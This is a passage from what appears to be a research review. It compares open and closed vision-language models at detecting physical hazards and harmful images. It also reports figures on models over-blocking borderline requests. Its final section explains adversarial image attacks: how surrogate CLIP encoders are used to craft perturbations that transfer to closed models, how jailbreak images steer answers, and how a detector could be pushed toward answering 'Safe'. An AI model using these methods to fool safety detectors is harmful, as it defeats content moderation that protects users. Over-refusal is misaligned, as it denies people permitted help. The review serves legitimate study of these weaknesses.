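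With the ready-made descriptions, the F1 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B shrank from 18 points to 3. Chakraborty and colleagues take this to mean that the models know the safety rules but struggle to extract the relations between objects from pixels. That is plausible, but the descriptions also spared the models much of the work of identifying what mattered, because GPT-5 had written them from the original scenarios and included only the key objects.

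The best open and closed models scored about the same on pictures of homes. In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 1,707 questions about photographs, generated images and videos, and panoramas. Some questions asked whether a scene contained any hazard, some offered four possible assessments, and the rest asked for a free description of the main hazards. GPT-4o graded the free descriptions, mostly for accuracy but also for brevity and coherence. The overall score is the average of the free-description score and the score on the other two types of question.

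The best open model without extra training, InternVL2.5-26B, scored 80.8, and the best closed one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 80.6. Scores varied far more within each group than between these two models. The closed Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.4, and the three versions of Google's open Gemma 3 scored between 33.4 and 39.8.

Open and closed models also led on different kinds of question, despite the tie. On yes/no questions, the open InternVL3-8B was right 90.6% of the time, against 82.7% for the best closed model. On free descriptions, which matter more for a detector that must explain its alarms, Claude 4 Sonnet led with 78.8, and the best open model without extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 75.7.

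Gemini 2.5 Pro had the oddest results. It scored 78.3 on free descriptions, almost as high as Claude 4 Sonnet, but got only 33.9% of the yes/no questions right, where guessing would get about 50%. It may have reported hazards in ordinary rooms, or it may have answered in a form that the scoring did not accept. These problems would affect a user very differently, but the accuracy figure alone can't distinguish between them.

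### What fine-tuning adds

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further on the hazards they want it to detect. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with three very small open models. Their method, SAGA, rewards the model for describing the scene before giving its verdict and for getting the verdict right. It also penalises attention outside the relevant part of the image, which requires access to the model's internals.

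About 24 hours of training on one graphics card raised Qwen3.5-2B's F1 from 0.35 to 0.81 and its sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.69 on 256 held-out images. The new F1 is close to Gemini 3 Pro's 0.86, though Gemini's figure covers all 1,207 images in the set.

Results outside the training material were weaker. On the team's 21 real photographs, Qwen3.5-2B found 1 of the 13 hazards before training and 7 afterwards. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested Gemma 4 2B on the 125 valid but probably harder images that Gemini 3 Pro had excluded from the test set. Training raised Gemma's sensitivity on these images from 19% to 35%, so it still missed about two-thirds of the hazards.

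Yu and colleagues trained larger open models on nearly 65,000 questions about homes. All of them improved on the TSHA test, and four of the five finished ahead of every closed model by a clear margin:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.5 | 84.0 |
| MiniCPM-4B | 78.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.2 | 82.5 |
| Ovis2-1B | 66.9 | 80.7 |

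These gains overstate the practical benefit. GPT-4o drafted the labels for both the training and test questions, and most of the improvement came on questions with fixed answers. The trained MiniCPM-4B got 99.8% of the four-option questions right but scored only 72.7 on free descriptions. It may have learned to recognise wrong options by how GPT-4o writes them.

Human graders, who rated the free descriptions of three Qwen models, saw much smaller gains. Where GPT-4o's grades put the 3B model's improvement at 10.4 points, theirs put it at 2.4. The human ratings also make size look more important than training:

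| Qwen2.5-VL | Human rating before training | Human rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 70.9 | 73.3 |
| 7B | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| 32B | 80.1 | 80.7 |

The 32B model without fine-tuning beat the fine-tuned 7B model by almost five points. Fine-tuning a small model is a good way to get reliable answers to a fixed question, such as whether a worker is wearing goggles. A bigger model seems better for open-ended descriptions of whatever might be wrong in a room.

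### Scenes that only look dangerous

In *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2025), Choi, Lee and Song found that VLMs tend to overreact when they have to label scenes simply as safe or dangerous. For example, they may mistake a person covered in ketchup for the victim of an attack. In *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026), Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues suggest that this happens because neither label fits a scene that is strange but harmless.

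They therefore asked for two separate judgements. A scene is hazardous if normal interaction with something in it would realistically cause immediate harm to people or seriously endanger property. It is anomalous if something visible clearly violates normal expectations for that place. Their 610 generated images cover all four combinations, and the tests used equal numbers of images from each.

The study tested six models: GPT-4.1, two Gemini models and three from Mistral. Each received several kinds of prompt, including one with instructions to reason in steps, looking first for hazards and then for anomalies, and one with four example images and their correct answers. Half of the test images showed hazards, so false alarm rates can be estimated from the published precision and sensitivity. Gemini 2.5 Flash is missing from this table because it often gave invalid answers to the step-by-step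 prompt.

| Model | Sensitivity, steps | False alarm rate, steps | Sensitivity, examples | False alarm rate, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 98% | 63% | 79% | 26% |
| Ministral 14B | 99% | 66% | 83% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 50% | 80% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 36% | 88% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 40% | 90% | 23% |

With the step-by-step prompt, every model found nearly all the hazards but also raised many false alarms. Telling a model to search for anything that could cause harm seems to make it report hazards even when there are none. The examples cut the Mistral models' false alarm rates by more than half, but those models then missed around a fifth of the hazards.

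GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the better trade-off with either prompt. Indukuri and colleagues compare the models by size and age, not by whether they are open or closed. Two companies' models did better than a third's, which is only weak evidence about closed models in general. Even the best combination, Gemini 3 Flash with examples, got about 23% of the individual hazard and anomaly labels wrong.

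The team then tried its prompts on the image set from *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, which has 100 safe and 100 dangerous scenes, counting strange but harmless scenes as safe. A plain prompt with the two definitions and no examples was significantly more accurate than the original safe-or-dangerous prompt (p = 0.0022). The prompt with examples, which was the best at finding hazards in the team's own images, did poorly here, especially with Ministral 14B. A prompt tuned on one set of images may therefore do poorly on another, so a tester should check it on new scenes before attributing the result to the model.

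### Warnings before a robot gets too close

The most recent of the five studies, *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite problem. It tested three open models of 7B to 8B parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, on 34,912 frames from robots moving among people and obstacles. The models had no special training for the task and were asked to label each moment safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. They received between 2 and 32 recent camera frames, in some runs with data on the robot's motion and the distance to obstacles.

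The highest accuracy was 73.4%, for Qwen2.5-VL, but 71.6% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. Across all 96 combinations of model, input and number of frames, no model detected more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%).

That figure is alarming, but the labels depended on exact distances, with "unsafe" starting at 0.35, 0.5 or 0.6 metres depending on the robot. Farooq and colleagues kept these limits out of the prompt to avoid giving away the labelling rule. A model could therefore detect that a person was near but lack the information to choose the right label. Labelling a frame "potentially unsafe" would also still have produced a warning. With 32 frames, Qwen2.5-VL gave that label to 31% of the frames that should have received it, and to 50% once it also had the motion and distance data.

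In Zhou's construction test, by contrast, Qwen2.5-VL raised far too many alarms, which shows that the same model can raise too many in one test and too few in another. The two studies differed in their prompts, pictures and choice of labels, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

Farooq and colleagues counted a warning as useful only if it gave the robot enough time to react and brake, plus a safety margin, and did not come many seconds earlier than that. InternVL, the weakest of the three models at labelling frames, gave better early warnings in several set-ups. Accuracy on single frames is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model that must warn in time.

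The study also found a limit to one advantage of open weights, which is that operators can see the model's internal probabilities. Qwen2.5-VL was usually more confident when it was right, but with 26 or more camera images and no other input, InternVL was markedly more confident when it was wrong. Using InternVL's confidence in that setting to raise or suppress alarms would have made the detector worse.

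### Openness, size, training and prompt

None of these studies isolates the effect of openness, because none tests the same model in an open and a closed version. The closed models also differ so much from one another that a buyer can infer very little about how well a detector will find hazards from the fact that it is closed. On Yu and colleagues' home pictures, Claude models beat Gemini models by about 19 points, but on Chakraborty and colleagues' laboratory images, newer Gemini models beat a newer Claude model by more than 20 points of F1.

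Size has a clearer effect within a family of models. On the household videos, Qwen3-VL scored 15.87 at 2B, 16.27 at 4B and 24.77 at 8B. InternVL3.5 scored 17.24 at 1B, 23.92 at 2B, 20.49 at 4B and 28.42 at 8B, so its scores rose overall but dipped at 4B. The trend doesn't hold across families, since the 2B InternVL3.5 beat the 7B LLaVA-OneVision, which scored 17.35. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so outsiders can't correct for size when comparing open and closed models.

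The effect of fine-tuning is the best established, since both studies of it tested the same models before and after. It is largest for small models and for questions that resemble the training material. Openness matters indirectly, because the gains came from people who could download a model and change it.

The prompt matters too, as it did in Sahraoui's construction test. Two of the studies tested Qwen3-VL-8B. Pu and colleagues prompted it to predict accidents and warn in time. It raised an alarm in 89% of the videos, and more than half of those alarms came too early. Chakraborty and colleagues prompted it to report only definite, visible violations and to infer nothing about future actions. It missed 48% of the hazards and raised almost no false alarms. The two studies also used different material, but Indukuri and colleagues found swings of a similar kind when they varied the prompt and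 kept the images fixed.

It is unclear how well these rankings apply to the models on sale in late 2026. The newest closed models in the comparisons are Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and even the November 2026 robot study used Qwen2.5-VL, which dates from early 2025. The narrow gap between the best open and closed models on home pictures could have widened or vanished since. To find out, a buyer would have to test current open and closed models side by side.

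## Open and closed models at detecting harmful images

Closed general-purpose models have usually beaten open ones at detecting harmful images, such as violent, sexual or hateful ones, whereas neither group was consistently ahead on physical hazards. Open guard models often beat both groups on harmful images, but their lead is clearest on images that their own developers collected and labelled.

### General models on UnsafeBench

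In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide an early baseline. They collected 10,146 images, about half of them AI-generated, and labelled 40% unsafe. The labels follow 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, ranging from hate and violence to spam. They tested one closed VLM, GPT-4V, and two open ones, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, both with 7B parameters. They also tested older, smaller classifiers such as Q16, which sorts images into morally positive and negative.

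These are some of the F1 scores:

| Category | GPT-4V (closed) | InstructBLIP (open) | LLaVA (open) | Q16 (small classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 | Not covered |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Harassment | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Health | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.44 | – |

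GPT-4V had the best or joint-best score in nine categories. It scored lower than Q16 on hate because it wrongly flagged 43% of the safe images in that category, against 17% for Q16. It missed fewer of the hateful images, 14% against Q16's 31%.

Scores also depended on whether the images were real or AI-generated. GPT-4V's score on hate was 0.56 for real images and 0.25 for AI-generated ones, while its score on political images was 0.61 for real images and 0.91 for AI-generated ones. Some of the small classifiers often missed AI-generated nudity in an artistic style and did poorly on grids of several pictures.

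GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost about $20 per 1,000 images, which helps explain why many researchers kept using small classifiers. These are cheap but inflexible. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that a detector trained only on sexual images can't switch to detecting self-harm or political extremism.

### Recognising a concept and judging it unsafe

As with physical hazards, a detector may recognise what an image shows without judging it unsafe. *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) tested recognition and judgement separately. It tested eight VLMs, of which only GPT-4V was closed, on 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as swastikas, assault and sexual harassment.

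In the recognition test, each of the eight models chose from four descriptions of an image, and five models were right 90% to 97% of the time. In the judgement test, the models answered general questions, such as whether an image was safe to view on social media, and called between 14% and 70% of the images unsafe. GPT-4V did best, and most of the open models scored below 58%.

When the researchers named the same concepts in words and supplied a blank image, the models called 81% to 95% of them unsafe. LLaVA-7B, for example, recognised 93% of the images but called only 37% of them unsafe, compared with 95% of the concepts in words. In one image of cyberbullying, it overlooked the words "You Loser" and focused on the person and the laptop.

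This suggests the models have learned the rule but often fail to apply it to images. The recognition test may overestimate their ability to identify the problem, though, because picking the right description from four is easier than detecting the harm without a hint. The test also excluded the one-third of responses in which a model refused or chose no option.

The team also tested three of the open models with context added to the question. When the question described a risky use of the image, LLaVA-7B objected 95% of the time. When it described an acceptable use, such as a documentary about extremist symbols, LLaVA-7B still objected about 74% of the time, twice as often as when the question gave no particular use. The other two models also objected more often with context than without it. The models may have reacted to words like "extremist" in the question, so a prompt that names the danger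 may increase false alarms as well as sensitivity.

### How developers make a guard model

Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, describe every stage of turning a general VLM into an open guard.

They began with a policy of nine categories, including hate, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty. Each category lists what an image "should not" contain and what it "can" contain. For example, the policy forbids illegal weapons shown with the intent to promote violence but allows weapons in a legal and safe context.

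The team took images from an existing research collection and added others from the web until every category had at least 100. Human annotators gave each image a category and one of four ratings: highly unsafe, moderately unsafe, barely safe or generally safe. For training, the team reduced the ratings to "safe" and "unsafe".

The team then trained the model to follow changes in the policy. It took images labeled "unsafe", rewrote the policy to permit the category shown, and changed the label to "safe". In other examples it permitted up to three unrelated categories and kept the label "unsafe". A model that ignored the policy text would get many of these examples wrong. A site can therefore edit the policy in the prompt without retraining the model, for example to allow cannabis in a country where it is legal.

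Finally, the training data for LlavaGuard included a rationale for each label. The team gave a VLM the correct answer before it wrote each rationale, because rationales written without the answer were often incoherent or ignored the policy. LlavaGuard writes its rating before its rationale, so the rationale can't influence the rating.

The finished set had 5,466 examples. The team used 4,571 of them to fine-tune two sizes of the open model LLaVA-OneVision, which took less than four hours per model on five graphics cards.

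### LlavaGuard against general models

Helff and colleagues tested LlavaGuard on 824 examples held out of training. The false alarm rates below are calculated from their published accuracy and sensitivity figures. The last column is also calculated from their scores and gives the share of forbidden images that a model called safe once the policy permitted them.

| Model | Type | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Newly permitted images called safe |
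|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | Open guard | 91% | 10% | 89% |
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Open guard | 87% | 9% | 86% |
| ImageGuard | Open guard | 83% | 41% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Closed general model | 56% | 10% | 82% |
| OpenAI moderation | Closed service | 45% | 11% | 55% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Open general model | 29% | 8% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Open guard | 1% | 0% | 100% |

LlavaGuard-7B found far more of the harmful images than GPT-4o at the same false alarm rate. Fine-tuning raised the sensitivity of LlavaGuard's underlying model from 29% to 91%. The row for OpenAI's service is less certain because its published precision of 47.5% is inconsistent with its other figures.

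The last column should be read with the others, as Llama Guard 3 Vision's results show. It called almost everything safe, so it was right about every newly permitted image without following the policy at all. Meta designed it to check conversations between people and AI models rather than images on their own. *ProGuard* (2025) says the categories and training data of such guards are still skewed towards text. Meta has since released Llama Guard 4, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes as a 12B model built from Llama 4 Scout.

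LlavaGuard had an advantage in this comparison because its training and test images came from the same collection, and the same team labelled both under the same policy. But when people reviewed its output on five other sets of real and AI-generated images, they agreed with 88% of its ratings, 87% of its categories and 81% of its rationales.

### SafeVision and the cost of checking every image

*SafeVision* argues that large general models are too slow and expensive to check images at scale, while earlier guards adapt poorly to new kinds of harm. It fine-tunes open InternVL2.5 models on a much larger set of about 525,000 training images, with six kinds of question about each image so that the model doesn't learn only to produce labels. Training also gives the words of the verdict more weight than those of the explanation.

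The 8B version of SafeVision takes 0.31 seconds per image with an explanation, while GPT-4o takes 5.0 seconds. Processing a million images one at a time would take SafeVision about 3.6 days and GPT-4o about 58. A GPT-4o customer could shorten that by sending many requests at once, so price may matter more than speed. A million images would cost about $20,000 at the rate Qu and colleagues reported for the older GPT-4V.

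SafeVision's accuracy lead over GPT-4o depends heavily on the test. In these four, a model had to name the right category as well as notice that something was wrong:

| Test set | SafeVision-8B | GPT-4o | LlavaGuard-34B | InternVL2.5-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T (SafeVision's own) | 92.0% | 83.4% | 72.7% | 53.4% |
| VisionHarm-C (SafeVision's own) | 91.3% | 75.8% | 54.5% | 75.1% |
| LlavaGuard's set | 79.5% | 65.8% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
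| UnsafeBench | 71.4% | 70.3% | 61.6% | 64.3% |

SafeVision led GPT-4o by 9 and 16 points on its developers' own datasets but by only 1 point on UnsafeBench. Similarly, Helff and colleagues found LlavaGuard 18 points ahead of GPT-4o on LlavaGuard's own data, but the SafeVision team found it only 3 points ahead there. The two teams used different versions of LlavaGuard and different measures, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much a guard's advantage can depend on who runs the test.

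A guard can save time by leaving out the explanation, though this may make it less accurate on images. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared small guards that return only a label with a slightly larger one that reasons first. On text, the best small guard scored within a point of the reasoning guard. On one set of harmful images, it scored 65.5 and the reasoning guard scored 70.9. Another guard that accepts images scored only 0.48 out of 100 on that set, so a guard that accepts images can't necessarily judge them.

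Some guards, like NVIDIA's, let the operator choose whether the guard reasons before answering. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, presents a family of open guards with a fast mode that returns a label and category, a slow mode that checks the policy rule by rule, and a hybrid mode that reasons only when it seems necessary. On a test that changed the rules at run time, the slow mode was right in 74% of cases, compared with 65% for the open general model Qwen3-VL-8B. Even a model trained for such changes got about a quarter of these cases wrong, so a site that edits its policy should retest its guard.

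### Harmless images with harmless words

An image and a text can each be harmless alone but harmful together. For example, a picture of a rooftop with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like" suggests a risk of suicide. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 general models on 8,187 combinations of a real image and a text. Annotators judged the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline cases mention a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a question about the history of a genocide.

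In the main comparison, the models had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the team counted borderline cases as safe. Six of the eight closed models had a higher F1 score than any of the nine open ones. The published accuracy and F1 figures also make it possible to estimate sensitivity and false alarm rates:

| Model | Access | F1 | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 74.6 | 82% | 19% |
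| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 70.9 | 80% | 22% |
| OpenAI o1 | Closed | 70.7 | 62% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 68.3 | 81% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 65.7 | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 65.0 | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 54.1 | 92% | 72% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | Open | 51.9 | 97% | 87% |

The best closed models led because they raised fewer false alarms, but they missed more harmful combinations than Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5-VL-72B did. One of those open models may therefore suit a site that can review many false alarms.

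The paper reports the same accuracy and F1 score for GPT-5 as for Claude Haiku 4.5, which may be a copying error. GPT-4o sometimes refused to give a label, so its false alarm rate may partly reflect refusals.

To see whether combining image and text was the problem, Palaskar and colleagues also had six models judge each input separately, this time with all three labels. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Access | Image alone | Text alone | Both together |
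|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 67.4 | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Closed | 65.7 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 66.3 | 66.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Open | 60.6 | 71.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 64.6 | 64.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open | 48.0 | 44.2 | 42.3 |

Most of the drops are small, but GPT-4o's is large. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did slightly better on the combination than on the image alone, so the claim that every model is consistently better at judging single inputs is a little too strong.

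The drop is much larger when the model has to combine the image and text to recognise the harm. The models were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but about 20% to 55% of the time when only the combination was unsafe. The second figure probably rests on a few dozen samples, because the paper lists 126 pairs of annotator judgements for this pattern and most samples had three annotators, and so three pairs each. The errors on the whole set are better evidence. In 34% of them, the model had judged both the image and the text correctly but still got the combination wrong.

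Asking models to describe the image and text before judging them together raised GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 9.1. It made almost no difference to the scores of the two Gemini models or Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

### Over-blocking and missed harm

Palaskar and colleagues also measured how often one closed and one open model refused to answer when the instruction stressed either harmlessness or helpfulness. Refusing a borderline request counts as over-blocking, and answering an unsafe one counts as missed harm.

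| Model | Instruction | Borderline requests refused | Unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (closed) | Be harmless | 62.4% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 (closed) | Be helpful | 10.4% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (open) | Be harmless | 23.4% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (open) | Be helpful | 30.7% | 42.5% |

Switching from the helpful instruction to the harmless one made Gemini miss less harm but block more borderline requests. Qwen changed less, and it did worse on both measures with the helpful instruction. With the harmless instruction, Gemini missed far less harm than Qwen but blocked far more borderline requests, so neither was safer on both measures. Two models are too few to show whether closed models in general respond more strongly to instructions. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of detection, since a model may notice the harm and answer anyway.

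### Why the rankings disagree

Like the household videos, many older tests of harmful content contain only unsafe cases, which favours models that flag everything as unsafe. GLM-4.1V-9B was right on 99.5% of one such test, MSTS, the best result of the 17 models. It came last on VLSU, which includes many safe and borderline cases. OpenAI's o1 detected only 19.1% of the cases in VLSBench, another unsafe-only test, but was among the best on VLSU.

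Six tests in *SafeVision*, each about a single kind of harm, probably share the weakness of measuring only sensitivity. NudeNet, a small nudity detector, scored exactly zero on five of them, including sets about cigarettes and weapons. If the scores had included safe images, NudeNet could have scored zero only by flagging every safe image.

The wording of the prompt also matters, as it did for physical hazards. In Qu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4V's overall F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.68 when the prompt defined the unsafe categories, and to 0.71 when it also told the model to forget its own definition.

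Training can also make a guard keep applying its old policy. LlavaGuard-34B scored zero on SafeVision's weapon test. *SafeVision* attributes such failures to training that generalises poorly, but the two policies also conflict. SafeVision's policy forbids any image containing a weapon, while LlavaGuard's allows weapons in a legal and safe context. If LlavaGuard kept applying the rule it had learned, it would have called many of the test images safe even when it recognised the weapons in them, and so failed to follow the new policy.

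Borderline cases are harder for people too. In VLSU, pairs of annotators agreed 94% of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all safe, but only 61% when all three were borderline. LlavaGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 94% on clear cases to 88% on ambiguous ones, and that of the general model it was built from fell from 65% to 56%. A test with many borderline cases therefore lowers scores, and its ranking of models depends more on how its annotators read the policy.

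A benchmark may also favor a guard model trained on similar images. SingGuard's developers trained it on part of UnsafeBench and held out the official test images. This is normal practice, but the guard still learned from images collected in the same way as the test set, while a general model may not have. A buyer can avoid this advantage by testing both models on recent images from its own site, labeled according to the site's policy. The main comparisons in *LlavaGuard* and *SafeVision* are dated because the closed general model in both was GPT-4o, from 2024.

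## Why some attacks made on open models work on others

Results on whether altered images transfer between models seem to conflict. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using only public vision encoders. These images misled closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with success rates from 22% to 100% in the largest tests. But in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open VLMs and found that images that worked on the model they were made to attack almost never worked on another.

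The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues used misperception attacks to change what a model sees, while Schaeffer and colleagues used output-steering attacks to push it towards a particular answer.

### Making one image look like another to the encoder

An attacker can try to make a detector mistake a metal bowl for a china plate by searching for a small change to the bowl picture that makes a vision encoder's output resemble its output for a photograph of a plate. Zhang and colleagues did this with encoders from CLIP, a family of open models trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. The target can also be a phrase, because CLIP represents images and text in the same form. In one test, the team altered photographs of historical events to match the words "fake news".

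With t for the target and f₁ to fₖ for the open encoders, the attacker looks for the change δ to the image x that maximises

sim(f₁(x + δ), f₁(t)) + sim(f₂(x + δ), f₂(t)) + … + sim(fₖ(x + δ), fₖ(t))

while keeping ‖δ‖∞ within the perturbation budget, usually 8/255 in this study. The closed model doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

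sim(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) give a reason for using it: CLIP's training compares images and captions by cosine similarity, so direction probably carries more of the meaning than length does.

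Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, (2, 0) for the bowl and (1, 2) for the plate. Their similarity is 2 / (2 × 2.24), or 0.45. If the attacker can move the bowl picture's output to (2, 2), it becomes more similar to the plate's output (0.95) than to the original bowl's (0.71).

A small budget can be enough because the changes add up. Suppose moving one pixel value by one step shifts the second number by 0.0000005. If the attacker moves all 602,112 values of a 448 by 448 image by 8 steps, each in the direction that helps, the number shifts by about 2.4, more than the 2 needed here. Moving each value by 8 steps in a random direction would typically shift the number by only about 0.003, because most of the effects would cancel out. Real encoders are not this simple, but the example shows why a deliberate change can succeed where ordinary camera noise of the same size does not.

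An attacker doesn't have to choose what the model should mistake the image for. Hu and colleagues pushed the representation of every image patch away from its original direction, so that a model would misinterpret the image.

### Why an unknown model may make the same mistake

An attack made on open models can work on a closed model if the closed model's encoder responds to the change in the image in roughly the same way as the open models' encoders do. This is plausible because developers train encoders on similar images and captions, and any useful encoder must somehow distinguish objects such as bowls and plates.

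Some models are similar because they build on the same earlier training. Hu and colleagues used public CLIP encoders to make altered images that fooled more than 20 models that label image regions, detect objects, write captions or answer questions. Some of these models used an encoder with a different architecture from the attacker's. But the team chose models that rely on CLIP's training in some way, and outsiders don't know whether a given closed model does.

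There is also evidence that separately trained encoders learn similar features. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared 44 vision and language encoders and found that the directions from one sample to another largely match across models, even when the positions of the samples differ. A misperception attack needs this kind of similarity to transfer, because the attack moves the picture's representation in the direction from "bowl" to "plate". The study also found that each model has a private component that does not line up with the others. However, it compared representations of samples, and two encoders can represent ordinary bowls and plates similarly yet respond differently to the same tiny change in the pixels.

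The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even across different kinds of data (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). If so, attacks might transfer more easily over time. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue against a strong version of the hypothesis. They found a mismatch between vision and language representations that they expect to persist at any scale. But their result is about images compared with text, so the representations of two vision encoders could still become more alike.

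Similar features don't guarantee transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many attacks on image classifiers, which only choose a label. A basic attack made on one classifier, ResNet-50, fooled that classifier 99.6% of the time. It fooled another network of the same type 36.5% of the time, and a network with a different architecture 7.5% of the time. One of the better methods fooled the network with the different architecture 46.3% of the time, so a poor result with a basic attack is weak evidence that a more careful attacker would also fail.

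Using several surrogates helps an attack transfer because it favors changes that work on all of them over changes that work on only one. Suppose one change gives a similarity of 0.95 on the first encoder but only 0.45 on two others, while another gives 0.80 on all three. An attacker using only the first encoder would choose the first change. Adding the similarities across all three encoders gives 1.85 for the first change and 2.40 for the second, so the attacker would choose the second, which is more likely to work on a fourth encoder. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) gives the same rationale for its attack, which also adjusts each encoder's weight during the search.

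In tests on image classifiers, *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that the success rate rises with the number of surrogates. With only a few, the results depended heavily on which ones the researchers picked. Variety may also matter. An attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) used a larger and more varied set of surrogates than an earlier attack and did better on closed models, but its method also differed, so the surrogates may not explain all of the improvement.

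### The parts of the image that matter

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that an altered image must meet to change a VLM's answer. The alteration must affect the target's encoder, and that effect must then survive the projector and the language model.

The team found that models differ greatly in which parts of an image they treat as important. They compared the top 20% of patches for each model, measuring overlap as intersection over union (IoU). The overlap was 0.16 and 0.10 between the SigLIP encoder and two CLIP encoders, and 0.11 between the open VLM LLaVA and each of those CLIP encoders. Two random selections of 20% would overlap by about 0.11, so most of these pairs agreed no better than chance. An attack that concentrates on the patches that matter most to its surrogate model may therefore change many patches that matter little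 to the target model.

Patches that matched a caption of the picture were a more stable guide, and their overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.22, about twice the chance level. Hiding these patches also removed more of the key words from models' captions than hiding the same number of patches at random. An earlier encoder-based attack had affected only 41% of the caption-matched patches.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues then built an attack that concentrates on the described objects. In a captioning test, it succeeded on 39.0% of images against Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% against InternVL3, compared with 31.4% and 31.6% for the best earlier attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the new attack's formula applies the 8/255 limit on pixel changes only as an average. It allows larger changes in the important regions, which may account for some of the improvement.

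For a hazard detector, the described objects would often include the hazard itself. A detector that correctly bases its verdict on the metal bowl may therefore be no harder to mislead than one that relies on irrelevant pixels. Good grounding makes a detector more reliable on ordinary images, but there is no reason to expect it to stop this attack.

### Images that steer the answer

Schaeffer and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests. They searched for an image that maximised the probability of a chosen harmful answer to each of many requests, without trying to make the image resemble anything. The equivalent attack on a detector would maximise the probability of the word "Safe".

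An attack image made on one model always worked on that model. In tests on 30 models, attacked one at a time, no image transferred to another model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Other images were then made on three groups of eight models, and each worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it.

This is surprising because using several surrogates is the standard way to improve transfer. The team suggests that there are so many possible images that a search can easily find one that works on eight particular models and no others. By their count, a 512 by 512 image can take about 10^2,000,000 forms, compared with at most about 10^100 for the short text strings in a well-known attack on language models. Attacking eight models took about as many search steps as attacking one, which fits this explanation.

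The team did find some transfer between models that were almost copies of each other. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were:

| Relation between the attacked and tested models | Result on the tested model |
|---|---|
| Same starting point, but extra training data for the tested model | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, against about 87.5% on the attacked model |
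| Same model after three times as much training | About 40%, against about 30% without an attack |
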